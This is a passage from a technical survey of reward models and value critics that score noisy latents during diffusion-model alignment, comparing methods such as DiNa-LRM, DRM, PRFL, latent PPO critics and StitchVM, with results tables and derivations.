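In the ablation, Liu and colleagues fixed the error variance at 0.25 for all noise levels, and average accuracy fell from 71.5% to 70.7%. All of that drop comes from HPDv2, where accuracy is 3.4 points higher with the noise-dependent formula. On the other three test sets, accuracy changed by about half a point or less, up or down.

The formula matters more when the model combines three noise levels. Combining them raises the average by a point with the formula but lowers it slightly with constant variance, which widens the gap between the two versions to 2.1 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that the formula leads the network to learn different things at different noise levels, so that the levels complement one another. HPDv2 still accounts for about three quarters of the gap.

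The choice of noise levels for training had a larger effect. With constant variance, a model trained only on clean latents averaged 64.9%, one trained only at t = 0.7 averaged 68.8%, and one trained at random noise levels averaged 70.7%. On HPDv3 itself, the clean-only model was less than a point behind the one trained at random levels; most of the gap came from HPDv2. Noise removes some of the evidence behind a label, but training on it seems to work partly as regularisation, by making it harder for the model to rely on misleading fine details that are peculiar to one dataset.

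### Reward gradients without the decoder

DiNa-LRM's practical advantage is clearest in reward-gradient training. Liu and colleagues used ReFL to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 150 updates, with either DiNa-LRM or HPSv3 as the reward. At 1024 by 1024 pixels, DiNa-LRM used 51% less peak memory than HPSv3, 71% less computation for the reward and 46% less for the optimisation phase. The savings come partly from avoiding the decoder and partly from using a much smaller reward model, and the comparison doesn't separate the two.

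PickScore, which neither run optimised, rose faster in training with DiNa-LRM than with HPSv3. DiNa-LRM also worked for training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which has a compatible latent space. But much longer training led to reward hacking.

In these runs, as in the original ReFL, the diffusion model estimated the clean latent late in denoising. The method then added fresh noise to that estimate, up to t = 0.4, and DiNa-LRM scored the result rather than any latent the sampler had passed through. The added noise puts the latent in the range where the reward model is most accurate, and its level doesn't depend on how far generation has progressed.

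DiNa-LRM therefore removes the mismatch between latents and pixels, as Liu and colleagues intended when they set out to build a general replacement for image reward models. It could score noisy latents throughout generation, but the experiments are weak evidence of how well it would do so. Its training does not account for what the policy will do with a latent next.

### Leaving the label as it is

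In *DRM* (2026), Zhang, Yang and colleagues also build their reward model from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and they make no correction for noise. They remove the last three transformer blocks and train everything that remains. Their 1.4 million pairs come from HPDv3, Pick-a-Pic and ImageReward. For each pair, they choose a random timestep, add noise to both latents and apply the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss with the original label.

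DRM is about as accurate on finished images as DiNa-LRM with one noise level. It scores 82.2% to DiNa-LRM's 82.1% on HPDv2 and 74.0% to 75.0% on HPDv3, and does better on the ImageReward test set, with 64.1% to 60.3%. The comparison is loose because the two models differ in their data, image size and amount of fine-tuning, but it gives no sign that a noise-dependent error term is essential.

DRM's accuracy on HPDv3 falls only from 74.0% on clean latents to 73.0% at timestep 500 of 1,000, perhaps because the preferred image in many of these pairs has the better layout as well as the better texture. Accuracy then drops to 65.1% at timestep 750. Pretraining affects accuracy far more than noise up to timestep 500 does. At a smaller image size, the same network reached 71.9% on HPDv3 after one pass over the data when it started from the generator's weights, and 63.0% after three passes when it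 started from random weights.

Unlike Liu and colleagues, the developers of DRM use their model to score latents during generation. Their training method, Step-GRPO, draws six candidates for the next latent from the same z_t, scores them with DRM, and turns the scores into group-relative advantages. They compared it with Flow-GRPO, which scores only finished images, on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium:

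| Reward model | Training method | ImageReward | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No training | 1.01 | 8.95 |
| PickScore | Flow-GRPO | 1.14 | 9.64 |
| HPSv3 | Flow-GRPO | 1.15 | 9.71 |
| DRM | Flow-GRPO | 1.14 | 10.07 |
| DRM | Step-GRPO | 1.17 | 10.28 |

Scoring only the finished images with DRM achieves more than four fifths of the gain in each column. Step-level scores add the rest, and Zhang and colleagues report that Step-GRPO converges about 3.5 times faster in GPU-hours. Oddly, training on HPSv3 produced a lower HPSv3 score than training on DRM did, though a longer or better-tuned HPSv3 run might have narrowed the difference.

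Calculating a group-relative advantage involves dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Near the end of denoising, the six candidates are almost identical, so this division enlarges even tiny, meaningless differences between their scores to the same size as large ones. LPO avoids this problem by discarding pairs whose scores are too close, but Step-GRPO as described has no such threshold.

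DRM can also guide generation without any training. Step-wise Sampling draws several candidates at each step and continues from the one DRM scores highest. With six candidates, the HPSv3 score rose from 8.95 to 9.49 and ImageReward from 1.01 to 1.15, while the time per image rose from 2.9 to 9.8 seconds. In that time, the ordinary sampler could produce three finished images and an image reward model could pick the best. The paper doesn't compare Step-wise Sampling with this approach, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on scoring the intermediate latents.

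### When the ranking changes with the timestep

A pair of finished images has one label, but a latent reward model may rank their noisy versions one way at t = 0.8 and the other way at t = 0.3. If a method scores each trajectory at a single timestep, its choice of winner can then depend on which timestep it uses. Xian, He and colleagues try to solve this problem in *Consistent Noisy Latent Rewards for Trajectory Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (ICLR 2026).

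Their reward model uses the whole diffusion model and adds learned tokens for the preference task, whereas DiNa-LRM uses only the earlier blocks. Their model also combines the preference prediction with the denoising score, the direction in which a small change would make z_t more probable. A diffusion model can calculate this direction from its noise prediction. Including the score is meant to keep the reward model compatible with noisy inputs.

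The accompanying training method, Trajectory Advantages Preference Optimization, generates images with a stochastic sampler and scores each trajectory at several timesteps. It looks for trajectories whose ranking is inconsistent and uses all the scores to avoid choosing the wrong one. Xian and colleagues report improvements in image and video generation.

However, a change in ranking is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose at t = 0.8 one latent has a 60% chance of becoming a picture with the right number of apples, and another has a 50% chance. The sampler adds randomness after that, so the second may well be ahead by t = 0.3. Both rankings would be correct for their own timestep. Checking for consistency helps identify the better finished image, but training on the early steps should ideally still favor the latent that was more likely to succeed at the time.

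*LatSearch* (2026), a method for steering video generation, changes the label for each intermediate latent. It assigns a reward based on the finished video's reward and the latent's similarity to the finished latent. Early latents therefore get a target that reflects how little of the video has formed. But similarity measures how far the video has progressed, not how likely it is to turn out well.

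*Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* only requires its scores to preserve the order of the final rewards, not to estimate the rewards themselves. This is enough to choose between candidates at the same step, but measuring how much a step improved a sample's prospects requires scores on a common scale.

### Absolute labels for video

Decoding is a bigger obstacle for video than for images because gradients have to pass through the decoder for every frame. In *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*, Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025) avoid decoding by building a reward model from the first eight of the 40 transformer blocks of Wan2.1, an open video generator. Their training method, Process Reward Feedback Learning (PRFL), uses this reward model.

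Their labels are judgments of single videos. Annotators rated Wan2.1's videos for physical plausibility and for deformed people or objects. Videos that passed on both counts became "good", those that failed on both became "bad", and the researchers left out the rest. During training they add a random amount of noise to each video's latent and keep the label. With y = 1 for a good video and 0 for a bad one, the loss is

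−[y log σ(r) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(r))].

Mi and colleagues justify copying the label by pointing out that z_t lies on a straight line between the finished latent and the noise. That argument is incomplete because many different videos could have led to the same z_t. The loss still accounts for this, because it is smallest when σ(r) equals the share of good videos among those that could have led to z_t.

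This share is close to a value function. PRFL's labelled videos came from the generator it later trains, or from a closely related one, so its reward model learns roughly how often the original policy succeeds from a given latent. LRM, DiNa-LRM and DRM learned from images from many other generators and have no comparable link to the policy. PRFL's estimate is still imperfect because the data omit middling videos and the policy changes during training.

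On test videos, the reward model was right 83% to 85% of the time in each fifth of the noise range. VideoAlign, a pixel reward model that Mi and colleagues used without retraining, reached 79% on finished videos. They also tried a Bradley–Terry loss on randomly matched good and bad videos. Average accuracy was almost the same (79.9% against 80.1%), but Bradley–Terry did better in the noisiest fifth (87.8% against 83.0%) and worse in the cleanest (73.5% against 77.0%).

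The reward model judges videos surprisingly well even when the latent is mostly noise. Coarse motion may survive the noise because a video latent contains so many numbers. But the dataset has only one generated video for each prompt and first frame, and the model receives both as inputs, so some of its accuracy could come from recognising which scenes tend to go wrong. Comparing good and bad videos of the same scene would rule this out.

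Noise again helps the model to generalise. When Mi and colleagues tested it on videos from two other generators, HunyuanVideo and Veo 3, its accuracy was 70% in the cleanest fifth of the noise range and 81% in the noisiest. They argue that the model had learned to rely on textures peculiar to one generator, which are present in nearly clean latents, while serious deformities remain visible through the noise.

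PRFL then trains the generator on latents that it actually visits:

1. Start from pure noise and run the sampler, without tracking gradients, to a randomly chosen point.
2. Take one more denoising step with gradients.
3. Score the resulting noisy latent and adjust the generator to raise the score.
4. Alternate these updates with ordinary diffusion training on real videos, to limit reward hacking.

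An update took 51 seconds and 67 GB of memory for an 81-frame video. The pixel version of ReFL ran out of memory when given all 81 frames. When limited to the first frame, it needed only 55 GB but took 72 seconds.

The table shows results for text-to-video generation at 480p on Mi and colleagues' own test set. Dynamic degree is the share of videos with substantial motion, and human anatomy is the share of frames in which a detector finds no deformities. The average also includes other measures and public benchmarks.

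| Training | Dynamic degree | Human anatomy | Average of all measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 84.2 | 81.0 |
| Real videos only | 44.0 | 92.8 | 84.8 |
| Pixel ReFL, first frame only | 38.0 | 91.7 | 84.0 |
| PRFL, noisiest third of steps | 51.0 | 87.5 | 82.3 |
| PRFL, middle third | 51.0 | 89.4 | 87.0 |
| PRFL, cleanest third | 44.0 | 91.5 | 85.0 |
| PRFL, all steps | 68.0 | 94.7 | 89.6 |

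Training on real videos alone gives nearly half of PRFL's improvement in motion and about four fifths of its improvement in anatomy. The pixel baseline is weak because its reward is computed from the first frame, which contains no information about motion. PRFL still has a clearly higher average score, and human raters preferred its videos to those of the other trained models.

LPO got nearly all of its improvement from the noisiest denoising steps, whereas PRFL gets the least from them. Training PRFL on those steps alone leaves the average below what real videos achieve without any reward. The reward model is about as accurate at those steps as at any others, so its accuracy on labelled videos does not reliably indicate how useful its gradients are. This may be because some of that accuracy comes from recognising difficult scenes, which gives the generator no information about how to change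 the latent.

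## Critics that predict the final reward from noisy latents

PRFL trained its reward model on labelled videos from the generator it would later train, or from a closely related one. A critic also learns from the policy's own runs, but it keeps learning as the policy changes and requires no manual labelling. A pixel reward model or an object detector scores the decoded final image, the kind of input it was designed for, and that score becomes the critic's training target for every noisy latent the policy produced on the way to that image.

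Suppose a prompt asks for four apples, the policy visits very similar latents in ten runs, and six of the ten final images are correct. The critic has six targets of 1 and four of 0, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is 0.6, the value of those latents. This training does not depend on whether a preference between two finished images still holds at t = 0.8, which was a problem for LRM and DiNa-LRM.

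A critic works only for the policy and reward it was trained on. One that has learned to predict GenEval scores can't be used for PickScore, and its predictions go out of date as the policy improves. LRM, by contrast, could be used to train a second generator with the same autoencoder without being retrained.

### Turning the diffusion model into its own critic

In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang and colleagues (a different group from the developers of SPO) build a critic that takes z_t, the noise level and the prompt, and never runs the decoder. They tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has a UNet backbone, and on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a diffusion transformer. The procedure has five steps:

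1. Copy the pretrained diffusion model. The copy becomes the critic, and the original is the policy.
2. Add learned query tokens, which gather information from the copy's visual features through attention. The transformer gets one at each of layers 7, 15 and 23, and the UNet gets one after its final feature map.
3. Pass the result through a small network, the value head, that outputs a single number, V(z_t, t, c).
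4. Warm the critic up. The policy generates images, the reward model scores them, and only the critic trains.
5. Train the policy and the critic together.

During the warm-up, the critic is trained by regression to minimise the average of (V(z_t, t, c) − R)² over the latents visited, where R is the final reward of a run. It needs this warm-up because a denoising network outputs an array of numbers unrelated to scores, so the new head's first values are on an arbitrary scale.

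The backbone already receives t, but Liang and colleagues also feed the noise level directly into the added layers, where it rescales and shifts the query tokens.

Alignment runs supply plenty of training data for these critics. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, each iteration produces 3,840 images with 50 denoising steps each, which gives about 192,000 latents labeled with the reward of their final image. The 50 latents from one image share a single reward, so they carry much less information than 50 independent examples would, but labeling them requires no annotators.

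### From values to advantages

To update the policy, training needs to know whether a denoising step turned out better than expected. This is the step's advantage, and the standard way to compute it from a critic is generalised advantage estimation. Let s_k be the state before step k, meaning the noisy latent with its noise level and prompt, and let r_k be the reward for the step, which is zero until the last one. Then

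δ_k = r_k + γ V(s_{k+1}) − V(s_k),

A_k = δ_k + γλ δ_{k+1} + (γλ)² δ_{k+2} + …,

where V counts as zero after the final step. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the advantage depends on what happened later in the run instead of on the critic's next prediction.

For example, in a three-step run with γ = 1, the critic might predict 0.3 before the first step, 0.5 before the second and 0.4 before the third, and the finished image might receive a reward of 0.6.

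| Step | Value before the step | δ, which is also the advantage at λ = 0 | Advantage at λ = 0.5 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

Basic DDPO would multiply all three steps by 0.6. With λ = 0, the second step gets a negative advantage because it lowered the predicted reward. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is R − V(s_k). The second step then gets a small positive advantage because the third step more than made up for that drop.

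Liang and colleagues use γ = λ = 1, so a step's advantage in any one run includes the randomness of all later steps. That randomness averages out over many runs, and if the critic is accurate, the average advantage is the change in expected reward that the step caused.

This choice also limits the damage from a bad critic. *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to stop drawing a given concept, proves that subtracting V(s_k) from the final reward leaves the average update unchanged. V(s_k) depends only on the state, which is fixed before the policy draws the next latent, so the subtracted term averages to V(s_k) times the average of ∇ log p over all possible next latents. That average is zero because the probabilities add up to one.

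When λ is 1, a critic that misjudges noisy latents makes the policy updates noisier but does not bias them on average. When λ is below 1, errors in V(s_{k+1}) can bias the updates because they enter them as if they were reward. In SPO, the judge's errors can change which candidate wins.

The group mean in group-relative training is also a baseline that estimates the policy's expected reward on a prompt at the start of generation. A critic learns to estimate this reward from training on other prompts, so it needs only one image per prompt, and it updates the baseline at every denoising step.

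### The policy update

Liang and colleagues update the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Let ρ be the probability of a denoising step under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the run. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) · A),

where clip keeps ρ within the range from 1 − c to 1 + c. If a step has a positive advantage, making it more probable raises the objective only until ρ reaches 1 + c. If the advantage is negative, the incentive to make the step less probable stops at 1 − c. This allows several updates on one batch of images, four per iteration here, without the policy drifting far from the one that produced them.

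The clipping range c is 0.00001 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.0001 for 3.5 Medium, whereas other applications of PPO often use values around 0.2. The range is probably so small because implementations for diffusion models tend to average the log probability over the thousands of numbers in a latent, which keeps ρ very close to 1. Before each update, Liang and colleagues also rescale the batch's advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Because of the clipping and rescaling, the result about unbiased updates holds only approximately in practice.

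### A latent critic against pixel critics

One experiment by Liang and colleagues comes close to testing whether the mismatch between latents and images matters for a critic. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1 as the reward for finished images and changed only the critic. The three alternative critics start from CLIP, BLIP and HPSv2.1, and score decoded images. The table also includes the paper's results without a critic.

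| Training | Critic | Final HPSv2.1 | Time to compute values | Time for a training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.173 | – | – |
| DDPO | None | 0.275 | – | – |
| Group-relative | None | 0.378 | – | – |
| PPO | CLIP | 0.332 | 33 s | 78 s |
| PPO | HPSv2.1 | 0.350 | 28 s | 52 s |
| PPO | BLIP | 0.361 | 35 s | 86 s |
| PPO | Latent | 0.391 | 10 s | 20 s |

All three pixel critics did worse than group-relative training, which uses no critic. This includes the HPSv2.1 critic, even though it starts out predicting the exact reward of a finished image. The result is consistent with half-finished images misleading pixel scorers. A poor critic mainly adds noise, so the lower scores after 300 iterations may reflect slower learning rather than a lower maximum score.

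But the critics differ in more than their inputs. According to the paper's appendix, the CLIP critic keeps both encoders frozen and outputs the similarity between image and prompt, so it has few or no parameters to train. PPO with this critic still beat DDPO by a wide margin, so some of PPO's lead probably doesn't come from accurate value estimates. The networks also differ in size and pretraining, and only the latent critic started from a network already trained to process noisy inputs.

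The pixel critics also take only an image and a prompt, so they have no direct information about the noise level, which can make their predictions less accurate. Vysotskyi and colleagues' critic runs CLIP on decoded noisy latents and predicts which level of reward the finished image will get. Its accuracy was 43.25% with the timestep and 29.75% without it.

The latent critic also depends on the noise level. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, training with the full critic reached an HPSv2.1 score of 0.364. When Liang and colleagues removed the noise level from the value head's inputs, the score fell to 0.350, below the 0.360 of group-relative training, even though the backbone still received t. Once the head had the noise level, adding the prompt made no useful difference.

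A fairer baseline would be a pixel critic that receives the noise level and is trained fully on the policy's runs. Zhao and colleagues had already built a similar critic, but the comparison doesn't include it.

There is also evidence that an image reward model can be a good starting point for a critic. In *VARD*, Dai, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) first tried a small, simple network as the value function, but it could not capture human preference scores well. They then adapted the reward models by training small added matrices. The adapted models learned quickly, with only eight warm-up training steps on batches of 32. However, for images they trained the diffusion model only on the last 10 of 50 denoising steps, when the decoded picture is nearly finished. Their result is compatible with that of Liang and colleagues if pixel critics work well near the end of denoising and badly while the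 layout is forming.

The latent critic's speed advantage is easier to interpret than its higher reward. It computes values about three times as fast as the pixel critics and trains 2.6 to 4.3 times as fast.

### Results against training without a critic

Liang and colleagues also trained both generators on five rewards, one at a time. Each score below measures the reward that the model was trained on. The text reward is the share of requested characters that a text recogniser finds in the image.

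| Generator | Training | CLIP | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | GenEval | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | None | 0.225 | 0.173 | – | 15.6% | 6.6% |
| SD 1.5 | DDPO | 0.323 | 0.275 | 0.219 | 54.6% | 23.5% |
| SD 1.5 | Group-relative | 0.334 | 0.378 | 0.241 | 58.9% | 25.2% |
| SD 1.5 | PPO, latent critic | 0.343 | 0.391 | 0.246 | 63.9% | 26.5% |
| SD 3.5 M | None | 0.228 | 0.175 | – | 20.1% | 0.0% |
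| SD 3.5 M | DDPO | 0.282 | 0.225 | 0.198 | diverged | diverged |
| SD 3.5 M | Group-relative | 0.301 | 0.360 | 0.230 | 96.2% | 56.5% |
| SD 3.5 M | PPO, latent critic | 0.303 | 0.364 | 0.232 | 97.6% | 58.8% |

(The paper's PickScores for the untrained models appear to be on a different scale, so the table omits them.)

The starting scores are far below those other papers report for the same generators, mainly because Liang and colleagues switch off classifier-free guidance throughout. They found that guidance raised the reward at the start of training but made later progress slower and less stable. With a guidance scale of 10, the reward fell late in training.

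The latent critic outscores group-relative training in all ten comparisons. Its largest lead is five points, on GenEval with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The margins are small on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where HPSv2.1 rose by 0.189 with the critic and by 0.185 without it. The paper reports no repeated runs, so any single difference could be due to chance, but a lead in all ten would be surprising if the two methods were equally good.

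The methods used the same number of generated images but not the same amount of compute. PPO trains a second network about as large as the policy, and the paper gives no training time for the group-relative method. PPO also used more distinct prompts, because it generates one image for each prompt instead of a group. Either difference could affect the comparison, because the margin is so narrow.

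Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback*, report a clearer advantage for a critic on Stable Diffusion 3. Their method, AC-Flow, does not use PPO. It repeats ordinary diffusion training on the model's own images and gives each noisy example a weight of exp(A), where A is the image's reward minus the critic's prediction. Replacing this with a group-relative advantage, which is the same at every noise level, gives a direct comparison:

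| Training | CLIP score | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.37 | 27.67 | 0.13 | 4.77 |
| Group-relative weights | 30.97 | 28.29 | 1.05 | 2.73 |
| Critic weights (AC-Flow) | 32.93 | 30.59 | 1.20 | 2.77 |

The reward was the CLIP score, so the gains in HPSv2 and ImageReward came without training on them. Across three seeds, the lead in CLIP score is about six times the larger of the two standard errors. Both methods lost much of the original model's diversity.

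For AC-Flow, however, Fan and colleagues add fresh noise to an image that the policy has generated and train the critic to predict the image's reward from the result, instead of training it on the latents visited during sampling. LRM also learns from forward-noised latents, but AC-Flow makes them from the policy's own images and uses a measured reward as the target instead of a human preference. The critic therefore learns the average reward of the policy's images that could have produced z_t. This is the right value if the sampler adds enough randomness to reach all of those images from z_t, but only an approximation for the deterministic sampler that Stable Diffusion 3 normally uses.

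### Keeping the critic stable

An untrained critic can do more harm than good. On GenEval with Stable Diffusion 1.5, Liang and colleagues varied the length of the warm-up:

| Warm-up iterations | GenEval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 54.2% |
| 15 | 63.9% |
| 50 | 61.4% |
| 100 | 59.3% |

Without a warm-up, PPO scores slightly below DDPO and well below the group-relative method, so the critic's entire advantage on this reward depends on the warm-up. Longer warm-ups help less, and the paper doesn't explain why. If warm-up iterations count towards the total of 300, a longer warm-up leaves fewer for training the policy. A critic that has fitted the original policy very closely may also adapt more slowly when the policy changes.

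Fan and colleagues had more serious trouble training AC-Flow. Without safeguards, the losses of both networks fluctuated wildly, the diffusion model's loss reached about 10¹², and the images became distorted. They fixed this with three measures. First, they rescaled each batch of rewards to run from 0 to 1, which brought the loss down to around 100. Second, they capped advantages at plus or minus 5, which reduced the fluctuations further. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, an accurate critic can never produce an advantage larger than 1, so the cap takes effect only when the critic is badly wrong. Third, they used group-relative advantages to guide the policy for the first 500 steps while the critic trained.

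### Steering with the critic's gradient

After training, the critic can also steer generation. Its gradient, g = ∇V(z_t, t, c), gives the direction in which a small change to the noisy latent most increases the predicted reward. At each denoising step, the sampler adjusts the predicted velocity:

v_new = v − η g,

where η sets the strength. The minus sign is there because v points towards the noise and the sampler moves against it. (The paper prints a plus sign, which suits a velocity that points towards the clean image.) For samplers that predict noise, the correction is −η √(1 − a) g, with a again the square of the clean latent's weight.

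This method passes gradients only through the critic, unlike the usual shortcut. In principle, it also allows steering by yes-or-no rewards such as GenEval, but Liang and colleagues tested steering only with HPSv2.1, CLIP and PickScore.

The experiments compared four strategies on generators already trained with PPO: critic guidance with a single sample, generating n images and keeping the best, guidance combined with best-of-n, and particle resampling based on decoded estimates. On HPSv2.1, a single guided sample beat best-of-n with Stable Diffusion 1.5. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it scored below best-of-n but above both the unsteered model and particle resampling. Combining guidance with best-of-n gave the highest score with both models.

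Guidance saves less compute than the n-fold advantage Liang and colleagues describe. It generates one image instead of n, but each guided step also runs the critic forwards and backwards. The critic is about as large as the policy, so a guided step should take roughly three times the compute of an ordinary one. Best of three would therefore be the fair comparison at equal compute.

Particle resampling performed poorly for Liang and colleagues, but Singhal and colleagues' version beat best-of-four on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Singhal and colleagues resampled at a few chosen steps, whereas Liang and colleagues resampled at every step, which makes unreliable early scores more likely to eliminate good candidates.

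Steering needs a better critic than PPO does. An inaccurate critic used as a baseline in PPO only adds noise to the policy updates, but when the critic's gradient moves the latent, every error in that gradient affects the image. The regression loss also trains the critic only to predict the right values, not to have the right gradient with respect to z_t. A critic can therefore predict rewards accurately and still give gradients of little use, as PRFL's reward model did at high noise.

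Dai and colleagues use the gradient of a value function for training instead of steering. At each denoising step, their method, VARD, adjusts the diffusion model to raise the predicted reward of the next latent, with a penalty for moving away from the original model's output. This extends reward-gradient training to rewards that have no gradient. One such reward is the image's compressed file size, which a small network of 11 million parameters learned to predict from intermediate states. With HPSv2 as the reward, VARD raised the score of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on unseen prompts from 0.270 to 0.359, compared with 0.343 for ReFL.

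### The same mismatch in robot control

Robotics researchers have run into the same problem with diffusion policies, which generate a robot's next action by denoising random numbers. Only the finished action affects the world, so the value function Q(s, a), the expected total future reward after taking action a in situation s, is defined on finished actions. But the policy's denoising steps operate on noisy actions.

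*Noisy-Space Policy Gradient for Diffusion Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Selim, Cipriani and Johansson, 2026) describes three earlier ways of handling this mismatch. Some methods use the critic Q only to choose among finished actions. Others pass gradients back through the whole denoising process, which is slow and can be unstable. Diffusion Actor-Critic (DAC) applies Q directly to noisy actions, which is similar to scoring a noisy image with a reward model trained on clean ones.

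Their alternative is a noisy-space action-value function. For a noisy action a_t at noise level t,

Q_noisy(s, a_t, t) = E[Q(s, a) | s, a_t],

the average value of the finished actions that the policy could produce from a_t. It is the value function V(z_t) again, with an action in place of the image and Q in place of the reward. The Jensen gap appears here too. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, the average of the two actions may be to drive straight into it.

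Selim and colleagues show that the gradient of this function is

∇Q_noisy = E[(Q(s, a) − Q_noisy) ∇ log q(a_t | a)],

where q(a_t | a) is the probability density of getting a_t by adding noise to a. With the straight-line noising formula, this reduces to the covariance formula that Kim derived for image rewards, with the finished action in place of z_0 and Q in place of the reward.

To estimate the gradient, the method runs the policy to the end from the same a_t, normally four times, and evaluates Q for each finished action. If two completions have values of 1 and 3, their average is 2, so the update moves the noisy action towards the second completion and away from the first. No network has to evaluate a noisy action, and no gradients pass through the denoising steps. Because each value also contributes to the average it is compared with, four samples give on average three quarters of the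 true gradient and two give half. Adjusting the guidance strength can make up for this.

The full algorithm, Noisy-Space Actor-Critic, learns Q and the policy from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. The table shows the total score for each group of tasks. D4RL scores are normalised, and OGBench scores are success rates on tasks in which the robot works from camera images.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best other earlier method | DAC | Noisy-Space Actor-Critic |
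|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 9 | 798.3 | 836.4 | 861.7 |
| D4RL AntMaze | 4 | 300.4 | 275.4 | 337.2 |
| D4RL hand manipulation | 2 | 145.4 | 145.2 | 168.5 |
| OGBench visual | 4 | 229 | 255.9 | 271.5 |

The largest gains over DAC are in the two large AntMaze tasks, where scores rose from 50.3 to 77.8 and from 55.3 to 78. In these tasks, a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze and gets a reward only at the goal. A method that treats a noisy action as a finished one should do worst on such tasks, because they often allow several good routes. The visual results are less decisive, since the differences on the two cube tasks are smaller than the variation between runs.

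DAC has nearly the same training objective and differs mainly in how it assigns value to a noisy action, so the comparison with DAC isolates the effect of the mismatch better than the comparison between latent and pixel critics does. Some of the gain may still come from tuning, because Selim and colleagues chose a separate guidance strength for each task, ranging from 0.3 to 100.

The results provide little evidence about the clean-image estimate, because DAC doesn't use one. Selim and colleagues compare their gradient with that of a single decoded action only in a two-dimensional illustration, where 80% of actions lie in a low-value region and 20% in a high-value region. Their gradient leads towards the high-value region, while the decoded action's gradient tends to lead to whichever region is nearer. But the decoder in this example just divides the noisy action by the clean action's weight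 and doesn't estimate the average finished action, so it is a weaker baseline than the shortcut used for images.

*Actor-Critic without Actor* (2025), by contrast, trains a critic on noisy actions at every noise level and generates actions directly from the critic's gradient, without a separate policy network.

Completing each action several times takes little compute in control because the policy is a small network that needs only five denoising steps. An update with four completions took 3.4 milliseconds, compared with 3.6 for DAC. Completing four images from one noisy latent would take far more compute, whereas a trained latent critic estimates their average reward in a single pass.

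## Turning an image reward model into a scorer of noisy latents

A latent critic learns one reward from one policy's runs, while LRM and DiNa-LRM learn human preferences from scratch, using preference pairs. Image reward models have already learned much about those preferences, so several methods use one as a teacher. The teacher scores clean images, and a student network learns to predict the scores from noisy versions of the images' latents. This requires no new human labels, because the teacher can score any image.

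### Why the regression gives the average reward

Training takes an image with latent z_0, gets its score r(z_0) from the teacher, and adds noise to make z_t. The student V receives z_t and t, and training minimises the average squared error:

E[(V(z_t, t) − r(z_0))²].

The student cannot match every target, because a good image and a bad one can produce the same noisy latent. Its best prediction turns out to be the average of the targets. Fix one noisy latent, so that the student outputs a single number v, and let m = E[r(z_0) | z_t]. Then

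E[(v − r(z_0))² | z_t] = (v − m)² + Var(r(z_0) | z_t).

The cross term vanishes because r(z_0) − m averages to zero. The variance doesn't depend on v, so the error is smallest at v = m. A flexible enough network can reach this minimum at every z_t and t, so the best student is V(z_t, t) = E[r(z_0) | z_t]. There is no Jensen gap because the student averages scores rather than pictures. For the latent that could become a good picture with the mug on either side, the target would be 0.8 in both cases, so the student would predict 0.8.

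The average is over the training images, each weighted by how likely it is to produce z_t when noise is added. It equals the policy's value function only if the policy generates the same distribution of images and its sampler is random enough to reach all of them. Suppose two training images, with rewards of 0.2 and 0.8, are equally likely to have produced a noisy latent. The student learns to predict 0.5. If later training makes the policy turn that latent into the higher-reward image 90% of the time, the true value rises to 0.74, but the student still predicts 0.5.

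*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment*, which gives this proof, trains its students on images from HPDv2 and from AVA, a collection of photographs with aesthetic ratings. It uses the plain average instead of the soft value because training was more stable. It also gives the diffusion layers an empty prompt, so the student cannot use the prompt to work out what the noise obscures. The prompt is used only at the end, when the reward model compares it with the image features. A policy with the prompt "a grey cat" will almost certainly draw a cat, but the student's average includes every training image that could have produced z_t.

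### Joining two pretrained networks

A student trained from random weights would need a lot of data to match its teacher. StitchVM, the method in *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment*, builds the student from parts of two existing networks. The first layers of a frozen diffusion model process the noisy latent, a small stitching layer translates their features for the reward model, and the reward model's later layers turn the result into a score. Neither the decoder nor the rest of the diffusion model has to run.

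The two networks have to join at layers with compatible features, and a cheap search finds them:

1. Add random amounts of noise to the latents of 200 images and record the diffusion model's features at each layer.
2. Run the reward model on the clean images and record the features from its early layers.
3. For each pair of layers, fit the matrix W that best maps the diffusion features to the reward model's features.
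4. Join the networks at the pair with the smallest error.

The third step uses ordinary least squares to find the W that minimises ‖WF − G‖², where the columns of F are the diffusion features and the columns of G are the reward model's features. The solution is W = GF⁺, where F⁺ is the pseudoinverse of F, so W can be computed without gradient descent.

The stitching layer starts as W plus a small correction network whose output is initially zero. It then trains together with the reward model's remaining layers for five passes over unlabelled images. For CLIP and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at 512 by 512 pixels, the search takes 0.7 GPU-hours and the training takes 9.3. At 1024 by 1024, the total is 24 to 32 hours, depending on the reward model.

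The search rules out bad joins but ranks good ones poorly. StitchVM also reports how often students trained for each layer pair in the grid matched images and captions correctly. Joining at a point past CLIP's early layers cut the rate from about 49% to below 5%, and fine-tuning could not repair the damage. Among the early layers, the pair with the smallest fitting error reached 48.3%, while the best pair reached 49.7%.

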